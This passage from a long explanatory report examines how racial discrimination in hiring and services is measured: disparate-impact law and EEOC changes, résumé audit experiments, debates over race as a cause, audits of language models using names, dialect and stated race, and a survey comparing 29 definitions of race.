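The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements would be presumed job-related, and employers would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. An employer with a test like the one in *Griggs* would start with a presumption in its favour, and without other evidence of intent, an auditor's impact ratio of 0.5 would count for much less than it does now.

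Neither the order nor the opinion changes the statute. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, and states can enforce their own laws (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*). The opinion has made it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

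The Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, may soon lose much of their official standing. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to withdraw its interpretation of them in a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. The EEOC later sent the withdrawal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. In October the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

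The EEOC also wants to end the EEO-1. Its Republican majority voted 2–1 for the proposal on July 21, 2026, and the comment period closed on August 24. According to the EEOC (2026), the reports cost employers almost $275 million a year. Its press release says that over two million employers must file, but the proposal estimates about 110,000, because most private employers with fewer than 100 workers are exempt.

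The EEOC argues that the Constitution lets the government classify people by race only for a compelling purpose and by narrowly tailored means, and that a yearly count of workers at firms nobody has accused of wrongdoing fails that test. It also fears that employers will respond to an imbalance by discriminating, or will take a balanced workforce as proof that they don't discriminate. Finally, it objects that the categories allow comparisons between Asian and White workers but not between Koreans and Indians. This is a fair criticism of the measure, though it could equally support more detailed categories.

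Opponents argue that without the reports the EEOC will struggle to find patterns that no single complaint reveals. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) quotes Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against the proposal, on a recent investigation of a California supermarket chain. The EEOC alleges that the chain failed or refused to recruit, hire or promote people who weren't Hispanic, and the chain's EEO-1 showed that nearly all its workers were Hispanic. The agency could still demand such records in an investigation, but it would have less information to judge whether a complaint might be part of a wider pattern. Former Democratic commissioners also say there is little evidence that employers routinely use the data for quotas.

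Another proposal may matter more for selection-rate audits. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda includes ending the Guidelines' requirement that employers keep records for analysing selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. These records can include the race of rejected applicants, which the EEO-1 never contained. A firm that stopped keeping these records could not calculate its own impact ratio.

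### Matched résumés

Researchers who send out fictitious applications don't need the employer's records. In the best-known experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered over 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés. They usually sent each employer four, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly put a Black-sounding name on one résumé in each pair. They counted how many applicants employers called or emailed back.

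| Résumés | White-sounding names | Black-sounding names |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% |
| Weaker | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Stronger | 10.8% | 6.7% |

Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned White-sounding or Black-sounding names to résumés and sent four in response to each job advertisement. Applicants with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, and a better résumé helped them more than it helped applicants with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in schooling or experience can't explain the overall gap. But four applications are far too few to judge a single employer, and most advertisements led to no callbacks.

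In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters describe a much larger experiment, which they designed to compare companies. They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. For each company they sampled up to 125 vacancies in different places and normally sent eight applications to each, half with distinctively Black names. Employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, and distinctively Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average. The impact ratio was therefore about 0.92, so these employers as a group would pass the four-fifths rule despite clear evidence that names affected their decisions.

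Companies varied widely around this average. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black names. Their method was designed to limit false accusations to about 5% of the companies identified, or roughly one of the 23. In a 2024 paper, *A Discrimination Report Card*, they named and graded 97 of the employers.

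Even this design gives only a rough estimate for one company. With 500 applications under each type of name and a contact rate of about 24%, a simple calculation gives a margin of error for the gap of about five percentage points. A company with the average gap of 2.1 points would therefore be hard to distinguish from one with no gap.

### What recruiters read into a name

The experiments depend on recruiters connecting a name with a race. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were much more common in one group's birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each. They dropped a few names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that were common among Black people but that many respondents did not recognise as Black.

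In S. Michael Gaddis's (2017) survey experiment, *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, people said which race they associated with various names. Respondents more often saw names as Black when less educated Black mothers commonly chose them (such as DaShawn and Tanisha) than when highly educated Black mothers did (such as Jalen and Nia). The results of a name experiment can therefore depend on which names the researchers pick.

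Suppose recruiters call back 10% of applicants they believe are White and 6% of those they believe are Black. If 90% of recruiters take DaShawn to be Black and the rest take him to be White, his callback rate is 6.4%. If only half take Jalen to be Black, his rate is 8%. The measured gap with White applicants is 3.6 percentage points for DaShawn and 2 for Jalen, although the recruiters treat perceived race the same way in both cases.

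Recruiters could produce the same numbers if they recognise both names as Black but think DaShawn sounds poorer. A researcher who picks the most recognisable Black names is also likely to pick names that signal a lower social class. Including White names that signal a similar class would help. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether names given by less educated mothers got fewer callbacks, and found no significant evidence of this within either race. But callback rates for individual names were noisy. Among the Black women's names, they ranged from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony, with only about 200 résumés for each name.

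The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a different problem in 1993. Matched résumés make applicants look equally good, but employers may be more uncertain about the unseen qualities of one group. Suppose recruiters call anyone whose overall quality they judge to be above 1 on some scale. The résumés lead them to expect an average of 0 for both groups, but they think quality varies more among White applicants, with a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.8 for Black applicants. They would call 16% of White applicants and 11% of Black applicants. If the researchers sent better résumés, with an expected average of 2, recruiters would call 84% of White applicants and 89% of Black applicants, reversing the gap.

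The size of the gap therefore depends partly on the résumés. David Neumark later developed a correction that uses differences in résumé quality. He applied it to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data and still found discrimination against Black applicants. Recruiters who read identical résumés differently because of assumptions about a group are treating applicants unequally by race. Heckman and Siegelman's objection is more about why recruiters do this, and how far the result applies to other jobs, than about whether they do it.

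### Whether race can be a cause

Researchers in these experiments change the names on résumés. Many statisticians would object to saying that this measures the effect of race on hiring, because they define an effect by comparing what happens to the same person with and without some treatment, and researchers can't assign a person a different race.

In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow propose treating race as a bundle of elements, including skin colour, names, dialect, neighbourhood, class and social norms. Nobody can change the whole bundle, but researchers can often change one element, or people's exposure to it, and measure the result. On this view, Bertrand and Mullainathan measured the effect of a racially distinctive name on callbacks. A study of accents on the telephone would measure the effect of a different element, so the two results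 could differ without contradicting each other.

This is useful for auditors because it makes them state which cue changed and who saw it. It also makes confusing race with class less of a problem, because class is one of the elements. Researchers then have to say whether the names also differed in the class they suggest, and test race and class separately if the difference matters.

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejects the idea behind such separation. On the usual account, an employer discriminates if it treats two people differently when they are identical except for race. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this works only if race is a trait that could change while everything else stayed the same. If race is socially constructed, many of the things that researchers hold constant,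 such as where people live and what others expect of them, help to define the category. Hanna and colleagues similarly describe race as relational and as a property of institutions.

Suppose researchers give Lakisha and Emily the same address in a mostly White suburb. The two applications match, but Lakisha is now an unusual applicant, and a recruiter may draw conclusions from that. If the researchers give her an address in a mostly Black neighbourhood, her application is more typical, but they can no longer attribute any difference in response to the name alone. Sen and Wasow would treat the name and address as two elements of race and vary each. Kohler-Hausmann would reply that neither has a racial meaning of its own. In her view, a recruiter reacts to "Lakisha" because of everything that being Black means in the United States, and researchers can't change the name while holding that meaning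 constant.

Kohler-Hausmann argues that name experiments can still be evidence of discrimination, but only together with an account of what the racial category means and why it is wrong to treat people differently because of it. Calling a difference discriminatory then requires a moral judgement as well as a measurement.

Both views allow much the same finding from a simple résumé experiment, that these employers called fewer applicants with these names. The disagreement matters more in audits of real applicants, where the auditor must decide which differences to adjust for. An auditor who compares only applicants with the same degree and address may remove part of the inequality under study. Under Sen and Wasow's approach, the auditor must say which elements the comparison leaves out, and under Kohler-Hausmann's, the auditor must also ask whether the employer should be allowed to rely on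 them.

### When the tests disagree

Suppose two firms accept only applicants with a university degree, and each gets 200 White and 100 Black applicants. An auditor calculates impact ratios from the firms' records and also sends both firms matched fictitious applications, all listing degrees. For simplicity, assume that real and fictitious applicants with degrees have the same chance of success at the same firm.

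| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants with degrees | 120 | 120 |
| White applicants selected | 60 | 60 |
| Black applicants with degrees | 30 | 90 |
| Black applicants selected | 15 | 30 |
| Impact ratio in the firm's records | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Success rate of fictitious White applicants | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate of fictitious Black applicants | 50% | 33% |
| Impact ratio in the name experiment | 1.0 | 0.67 |

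Firm A treats applicants with the same degree alike, so the name experiment shows no disparity. The records show a large one because far fewer of its Black applicants have degrees. Whether the disparity is unlawful depends on whether the job really requires a degree, which neither ratio measures.

Firm B recruits at a historically Black university and gets an unusually well-qualified group of Black applicants. Its recruiters reject many of them because of their race, but the firm still selects 30% of each racial group. Deliberately rejecting people because of their race is unlawful even when selection rates are equal. The Supreme Court also ruled in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that an employer cannot defend a discriminatory test by pointing to a balanced final result.

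The tests also cover different parts of hiring. A name experiment normally ends when an employer replies, since a fictitious applicant can't attend an interview. It covers only jobs that accept applications from strangers, so it misses jobs that go to employees' friends. Selection rates can include interviews and final offers, but they leave out people who never applied because they had heard that the firm treats Black workers badly.

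Finally, a selection-rate audit and a résumé experiment can put the same person in different groups. Emily Miller, the invented Black applicant whose name leads a recruiter to assume she is White, may get through the résumé stage as easily as a White woman. If an interviewer then rejects her because she is Black, an audit that uses her self-reported race will count the rejection among Black applicants. A résumé experiment would use her name to represent a White applicant.

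## Language models: names, dialect and stated race

Researchers can run a résumé experiment on a language model by sending it the same application under different names. But models also answer medical questions, read interview transcripts and hold long conversations, so auditors have added other cues for race. They may rewrite a request in a dialect that many Black Americans speak, add an earlier chat before it, or state the user's race. Most audits use one of these cues and report the result as the model's racial bias, which assumes that another cue for the same group would give the same result.

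In these audits the auditor assigns race by choosing the cue, and the model may not infer the race the auditor had in mind.

### Four cues for the same group

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested this assumption with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). The prompts were questions about whether a symptom needed a doctor, what starting salary to ask for, or whether treatment such as unpaid overtime was illegal. The right answer never depended on the user's race. They put the questions to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2, both without a cue and with each of four cues.

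| Cue | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Name | A stored note giving the user's name, such as Tyrone |
| Stated race | A stored note that the user is, for example, a Black male |
| Chat history | An earlier conversation between a Black or White user and an AI model |
| Dialect | The question itself in African American English, such as "I done had unexplained weight loss" |

African American English has its own grammatical rules, and many but not all Black Americans speak it. GPT-5 nano translated the questions into the dialect, and a native speaker checked all 546 components and corrected two.

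For each question, Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with one, which gave them a list of changes for each cue. The correlation between two lists is close to 1 if both cues raise and lower the answers to the same questions, and close to 0 if the changes are unrelated.

| Cues compared, for the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
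| Two different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Two different collections of chats | 0.92 |
| Names and stated race | 0.84 |
| Chat history and the other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect and the other cues | 0.49 |

Changing the kind of cue altered the pattern of answers more than changing the user's race did. The average correlation was 0.98 between Black and White users with the same cue, but 0.66 between different cues for the same group. In a smaller set of repeated runs, GPT-5.2's average salary recommendation ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 depending on the cue. The gap between Black and White users was at most 1.8%, or about $1,600 on a salary of $90,000.

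These correlations do not measure the racial gap itself. If a model recommended that every Black user ask for $5,000 less than a White user, the two lists would still correlate perfectly.

Subtracting the same no-cue answers from every list also makes some of the cues look more alike than they are. The models' answers vary by chance, and any chance error in the no-cue answers appears in every list. If no cue had any effect, two name lists would still correlate at nearly 1, because averaging over 100 names per group removes most of the other noise. Dialect would correlate with names at about 0.7, because it has only one version of each question. The correlation of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that names have a consistent effect. But chance alone would also make chat histories correlate with names at close to 1. The actual correlations for chat histories and dialect are both well below what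 chance predicts, so the cues do seem to have different effects.

### Where the gap changes direction

Tonneau and colleagues also divided the average result for Black users by the average for White users. A ratio above 1 means that Black users were more often told to seek care, were more often told that the law was on their side, or were given higher salary figures. They counted a reversal when one cue gave a ratio above 1, another gave a ratio below 1, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

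| Advice | Model | Lowest ratio from any cue | Highest ratio from any cue | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | GPT-5.2 | 0.993 | 1.077 | Yes |
| Health | Llama 3.1 | 0.983 | 1.025 | Yes |
| Health | OLMo 2 | 1.001 | 1.075 | No |
| Legal | GPT-5.2 | 0.959 | 1.024 | Yes |
| Legal | Llama 3.1 | 0.950 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Legal | OLMo 2 | 0.984 | 1.063 | Yes |
| Salary | GPT-5.2 | 0.999 | 1.018 | Yes |
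| Salary | Llama 3.1 | 0.994 | 1.015 | Yes |
| Salary | OLMo 2 | 0.920 | 1.006 | Yes |

Eight of the nine rows contain a reversal, but some are trivial. In Llama's legal advice, Black users are 5% worse off with one cue, and there is practically no gap with the most favourable cue. GPT-5.2's lowest salary ratio corresponds to a difference of $90 on a salary of $90,000. The reversal in GPT-5.2's legal advice is more serious, because an auditor using one cue would report that Black users were about 4% less likely to hear that the law was on their side, and an auditor using another would report that they were about 2% more likely.

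Individual cues disagreed with the majority of cues in the same row 32.4% of the time. Dialect disagreed in six of the nine rows and chat history in five. But the majority is not a neutral standard, because three of the seven or eight cues in each row are lists of names, which tend to agree with each other.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reached a similar conclusion with seven models and more varied tasks, such as checking medical claims and writing about political issues. They compared names, stated identity and chat histories, but not dialect. The cues correlated strongly overall, but findings about which groups the models treated differently still depended on the cue. Very explicit cues produced larger gaps than subtle ones.

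### Whether the model infers race at all

The cues differ partly because models often don't connect them with a race. Tonneau and colleagues showed each model the prompts with Black cues and asked it to classify the user as Black, White or unknown.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Names, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
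| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Chat history | Under 2% | 0% | Under 1% |

The percentages are the share of users each model classified as Black. GPT-5.2 did best with a list that included names such as Jamarion and Quanisha, and worst with one that included Andre and Naomi. If a model doesn't recognise a name as Black, a name audit may find only a small gap even if the model would treat a user it recognised as Black quite differently. The same problem arises with human recruiters. Still, a model's answer to a direct question about race is only indirect evidence of what affects its advice on salaries.

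The race a model inferred usually predicted its answers better than the race the researchers had signalled. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher for users it inferred were Black than for users it inferred were White, after controlling for signalled race and the prompt's reading level. Signalled race made a difference of only $238.

A cue can also change a model's answer without any sign that the model has inferred race. OLMo 2 never classified a writer of African American English as Black, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower for those writers. It may have responded to the grammar, the simpler sentences or the informal tone. This looks more like disparate impact than differential treatment, because the wording lowers the recommended salary for anyone who writes this way. But Black users are much more likely to write this way, and a lower recommendation harms them just as much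 whether or not the model inferred their race.

### How dialect became part of model audits

The most influential work on dialect is an older paper, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024). They adapted a method in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave tweets in African American English or Standard American English to 12 versions of five models, up to GPT-4. In some tests, the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They then measured the probability the models assigned to different words as descriptions of the speaker.

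The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the researchers told the models that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used Standard American English. These figures show that dialect influenced the models' judgements, but they do not measure how much it would matter in a real trial, because no court decides cases this way.

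When Hofmann and colleagues asked directly about African Americans, the models described them much more positively. GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, gave more favourable descriptions than GPT-3, which was not. But the feedback made no significant difference to the associations with dialect. An auditor who tested only stated race would have missed those associations and concluded that the problem was largely solved.

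A dialect can also signal social status. Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English, which many White Americans speak, and concluded that a general bias against dialects could not adequately explain their results. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, used another method to separate race from status. They gave ten open-weight models 260 sentences in four kinds of English and measured how strongly each model associated the speaker with words such as "reliable" or "risky". The prompts concerned a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate.

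All ten models judged African American English and Nigerian Pidgin more negatively than Standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin did worst overall. Nigerian Standard English, the variety taught and used in formal settings, did better than Standard American English when the speaker was a possible tenant, but worse when the relationship was more personal. Both Nigerian varieties suggest a Black African speaker, so race alone can't explain the difference between them. Two native speakers checked the Nigerian sentences, but a language model wrote them, so the results may not hold for text that Nigerians write themselves.

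### Names and dialect give opposite results

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested names and dialect on the same 19 models. Researchers and companies increasingly use such models to label text, for example marking whether a message is toxic or whether its author seems hireable. In one experiment, Törnberg changed only the name in 211 short biographies. In the other, the models read 35 pairs of short texts with the same content in African American English and Standard American English.

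| Label | Black names compared with White names | African American English compared with Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 percentage points | −30.5 percentage points |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 percentage points | −14.8 percentage points |

All 19 models favoured Black names when judging whether someone was hireable, but they also penalised the dialect. An employer who tested only names would conclude that the models slightly favoured Black applicants, and might then use them to score written answers, where the models are strongly biased against applicants who use the dialect.

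The largest dialect effect, a gap of 77 percentage points, was on whether a text had a professional tone. This gap is harder to interpret as a judgement about the speaker, because the test sentences used "ain't" and dropped the final "g" in words ending in "-ing", which many readers consider informal in any dialect. The hireability result is better evidence of harm, although it comes from only 15 pairs of introductions.

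Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias auditors most often look for, since anyone can compare scores for names such as Emily and Lakisha. This fits Hofmann and colleagues' finding on human feedback, but no one has tested it by training a model with and without such a correction. Another possible reason is that a name changes one or two words, while a dialect changes the grammar of the whole text and so may affect the model's output much more.

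### Recent tests in hiring and health care

The most careful recent name audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found almost no effect. Earlier work on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. To test whether this pattern also appeared in hiring, lending and emergency care, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

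Vohra and Ravikiran specified their main test before collecting data and did not find the reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons of race and gender remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted about 56% of applications. The rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White names, a difference within the margin of error. The impact ratio was about 0.996, compared with 0.92 in the largest résumé experiment on human employers.

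The audit was also precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the biggest one in the charity study, but not to rule one out in lending or emergency care. Names were the only cue to race, and each area had just 12 basic profiles.

When four applications were identical except for names of different races, the models always ranked them equal. They also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so an auditor can learn little about race from equal ranks. When asked in a separate session what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which the models seldom described as a test. In those rankings, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any racial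 or gender difference they measured.

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) stated the candidate's race in the profile instead. They asked six small open-weight models to act as recruiters and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. One version of each job advertisement welcomed underrepresented groups, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit".

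| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive advertisement | "Cultural fit" advertisement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

Black candidates' scores fell the most when the wording changed, but White candidates had the lowest average score with both versions. An auditor would therefore report a penalty for Black candidates after comparing advertisements, but for White candidates after comparing candidates for the same job. The scores may reflect whether the advertisement suggested that the employer would welcome the candidate. Even so, a job site that relied on them would recommend the "cultural fit" jobs to Black users less strongly than the inclusive ones, and the difference would be larger than for White users.

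In medicine, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) compared stated race with names across 17 models, including Beam, an open-weight model released by Reflection AI in October 2026. The models rated patients' pain and decided whether to give opioids. Studies of American doctors have repeatedly found that they undertreat pain in minority patients, but none of the 1,386 comparisons with White men was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study.

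Six differences survived a weaker correction within individual models, all from stated race and all favouring Black patients. Beam, for example, rated Black women's pain 0.17 points higher than White men's on a scale from 0 to 10. This is only weak evidence that stated race works differently from names. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher when the prompt stated their race and 0.14 points higher when it gave only a name, but only the first difference passed the test. The opioid results were less precise, so moderate gaps remain possible there.

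The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's race did. The same White male patients got a high opioid dose in 6% of one model's responses and 93% of another's.

Young and Matthews did not test dialect, and none of the dialect studies above covers a model from the second half of 2026. The newest evidence that race makes little difference therefore comes from tests that used names or stated race. In earlier models, too, such tests mostly found smaller gaps than dialect tests did, or gaps in Black people's favour.

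### Matching the cue to the use

An auditor should use the cue that the system will receive in practice. In résumé screening, this is usually the name, since most applicants write in standard English and don't state their race. But Young and Matthews cite research in which nine open-weight models could infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés without names. An employer who hides names therefore still needs an audit, preferably with real résumés that mention colleges, clubs and neighbourhoods.

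Dialect is the better cue for a system that reads interview transcripts, messages or other free text. But the existing tests use tweets, short introductions and translated questions, not transcripts of real speech. Transcription may add its own bias, since Abdullah and Orji cite research showing that court transcribers often misrecorded testimony in African American English. People also mix dialect with standard English, and it is unclear how much dialect it takes to change a decision in current models. Auditors need to compare African American English with dialects that White people speak, because a comparison with standard English alone can't separate race from status or informality.

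Stated race suits audits of systems that store users' race in their profiles. If a system never receives such a statement, an audit that uses one could exaggerate the gap or even get its direction wrong. For a chatbot without such profiles, the conversation itself is the most realistic cue. Weeber and colleagues found that no artificial cue consistently reproduced the effects of real chats. The best substitute depended on the task and on whether they were studying race, gender or age.

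The matching rule is plausible but untested. To test it, researchers would need to audit a working system with several cues, then check which cue's audit best predicted the gaps among the system's real users. They would also need to study combinations of cues. If a firm screens Daniela Reyes's résumé with one model and scores a transcript of her interview with another, the first model receives a Hispanic surname and the second receives her way of speaking. None of these studies followed the same applicant through both steps.

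## One survey, 29 definitions of race

The Florida court records, Wisconsin schools and Texas highway stops involve different people as well as different domains, so they can't show whether one definition of race would work equally well in all three. A more direct test is to compare several definitions across several outcomes for the same people. *A Roadmap for Inequality Research* (Williams-Baron and Saperstein, 2026) does this with the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed 12,686 Americans since 1979, when they were 14 to 22 years old. Saperstein and Penner used the same survey to argue that prison changes how people are classified by race.

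### Four measures and 29 definitions

The survey measured race in four ways.

| Measure | Who assigned race | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Screening variable, 1978 | Survey staff, using interviewers' observations, the father's race, the language spoken at home and a list of Spanish surnames, among other things | Black, Hispanic, or neither |
| Origins, 1979 | The respondent | Up to six from a list of about 30, such as Cuban, Irish or Black |
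| Race, 2002 | The respondent | Census categories, with a separate question about Hispanic origin |
| Observed race, 17 rounds from 1979 to 1998 | The interviewer, after the interview | Black, White or Other |

The screening variable is the default. The survey's user guide recommends it, and every download of the data includes it. Researchers often relabel its "neither" group as White, although the group includes Asian and Native American respondents.

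If Daniela Reyes, the fictional New Jersey resident, had been in this survey, the default would probably have listed her as Hispanic because of her surname. She might have chosen "Other Hispanic" in 1979, and both "Hispanic" and "some other race" in 2002. Interviewers might have marked her as Black in some years and Other in the rest.

Researchers still have to choose how to code each measure. They can put someone who reported Black and Irish origins in a single multiracial group or count that person in both categories. A Hispanic answer can replace a person's race or stand alongside it. For observed race, researchers can use the percentage of interviews in which a person was seen as Black, or whether this happened always, sometimes or never. Williams-Baron and Saperstein tested three versions of the default, ten of the 1979 answers, seven of the 2002 answers and nine of observed race, for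 a total of 29 definitions.

They used each definition to predict five outcomes: hourly wages, annual salary, the share of weeks unemployed, symptoms of depression at age 40, and whether a school had suspended or expelled the person by 1980. The first three mostly cover 2002 to 2006. They analysed women and men separately, which gave ten tests.

### Scoring the definitions

A definition with more categories will nearly always fit the data at least slightly better, even if the extra categories capture only chance differences. To allow for this, Williams-Baron and Saperstein used two standard scores, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

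AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here L is the likelihood, meaning the probability the model assigns to the observed outcomes, and n is the number of people. The model estimates k quantities, and k rises with the number of categories. Lower scores are better, and statisticians usually treat a difference of ten points as very strong evidence for the lower-scoring model.

BIC penalizes extra categories more heavily than AIC does. In the analysis of 3,680 women's wages, each extra category adds a penalty of 2 points to AIC and about 8 to BIC. The most detailed version of the 1979 answers has 15 more categories than the default, so its penalty is 30 points larger under AIC and 123 points larger under BIC.

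The table shows the best definition for three of the outcomes. The number in brackets is how many points the default trailed it by.

| Outcome | Women, by AIC | Men, by AIC | Women, by BIC | Men, by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wages | Detailed origins, 1979 (52) | Detailed origins, 1979 (56) | Always, sometimes or never seen as Black (14) | Always, sometimes or never seen as White (21) |
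| Unemployment | Census categories, 2002 (52) | Census categories, 2002 (71) | Census categories, 2002 (31) | Census categories, 2002 (50) |
| School discipline | Detailed origins, 1979 (25) | Detailed origins, 1979 (50) | Share of interviews seen as Black (11) | Share of interviews seen as Black (15) |

The default definition was not the best fit for any outcome. It trailed the best definition by 11 to 71 points, and by 32 on average, but it did not always come last. The detailed origins fit wages clearly better than the default by AIC, but according to the published totals, their BIC is worse than the default's by 41 points for women and 37 for men.

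A large lead in points can also mean only a small improvement in prediction. Going by the published scores, the default accounts for about 1.7% of the variation in women's wages and the detailed origins for 3.9%. For men, the figures are about 7.6% and 9.7%.

Some of the improvement comes from differences that broad categories hide. With other reported origins held constant, women who reported Cuban origin earned about 31% more than women who did not, while women who reported Mexican origin earned about 13% less. A single Hispanic category averages these differences. In 16 of 30 tests, dividing people into Hispanic and non-Hispanic predicted outcomes less accurately than ignoring race.

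Definitions that put people of more than one race in a single group also did badly. In all ten tests, at least one definition that counted people in every category they chose had a better AIC than the definitions that put each person in only one category. American schools report each pupil's race in only one category, so a district's "two or more races" column may be a poor guide to how those pupils fare.

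### Adding observed race to self-identified race

Williams-Baron and Saperstein then used the best self-identified definition and the best observed one together. In eight of the ten tests, this improved AIC by 5 to 31 points over the best single measure. In the other two, the gain was only one or two points.

They also report that the combination improved BIC in three tests, by 7, 33 and 60 points. The two larger figures seem to be mistakes, because for each, the published table gives the same value for AIC and BIC, which is impossible with thousands of respondents. Recalculating BIC from the formula turns the 60-point gain for men's unemployment into about 13, and the 33-point gain for men's depression into a loss of about 11.

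Williams-Baron and Saperstein's main example is school discipline among women. Using self-identified origins alone, the model predicted that 29.2% of women who identified as Black had been suspended or expelled from school. When they added observed race, the prediction for identifying as Black fell by a quarter, to 21.9%. The prediction for women whom interviewers always saw as Black was 25.4%. They think this suggests that how teachers and other school staff perceive a pupil's race plays an important role.

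In a hypothetical school, staff suspend 30% of the girls they see as Black and 10% of all other girls, regardless of how the girls identify. Of 100 girls who identify as Black, the staff see 90 as Black. They suspend 27 of those 90 and one of the other ten, so the suspension rate among girls who identify as Black is 28%. A model that included both self-identified race and the staff's perceptions would attribute the whole gap to the perceptions, and it would predict a 10% chance of suspension for a girl who identified as Black but wasn't seen as Black.

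In the real data, self-identified race still helped predict discipline after the model included observed race. This could mean that poorer schools or neighbourhoods also contributed to the gap, or that interviewers perceived some girls' race differently from how their teachers did. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't record the teachers' perceptions.

There are other reasons for caution. Fifteen of the 17 rounds in which interviewers recorded race came after 1980, so most of their impressions are of adults, years after any school discipline. Most women who identified as Black were probably also seen as Black at nearly every interview. If so, the model relied on a small number of women to separate self-identified race from observed race. Adding observed race improved AIC by only five points for women and two for men.

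### Does the domain decide which measure fits?

Hanna and colleagues recommend measuring race differently in each domain, but these results more clearly support choosing a measure for a particular outcome than for a whole domain. By AIC, detailed origins fitted best for wages and the 2002 census categories fitted best for unemployment, although both outcomes belong to the labour market. Detailed origins also fitted best for school discipline, which belongs to a different domain.

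The unemployment result may be misleading, though. Williams-Baron and Saperstein suggest that the 2002 answers did well because they were closer in time to the unemployment, or because the question was worded differently. But for wages, the 1979 answers did better despite being more than 20 years old.

Missing data might explain the difference. The analysis of men's unemployment covers all 6,403 men in the original sample. But only 61% of all respondents took part in 2002, and the survey had stopped following some groups long before, so it cannot have recorded every man's unemployment between 2002 and 2006. If the analysis counted men without data as having had no unemployment, the 2002 categories would have an unfair advantage. They put the men who missed that interview in a separate group, and being in that group would predict zero unemployment well for reasons unrelated to race.

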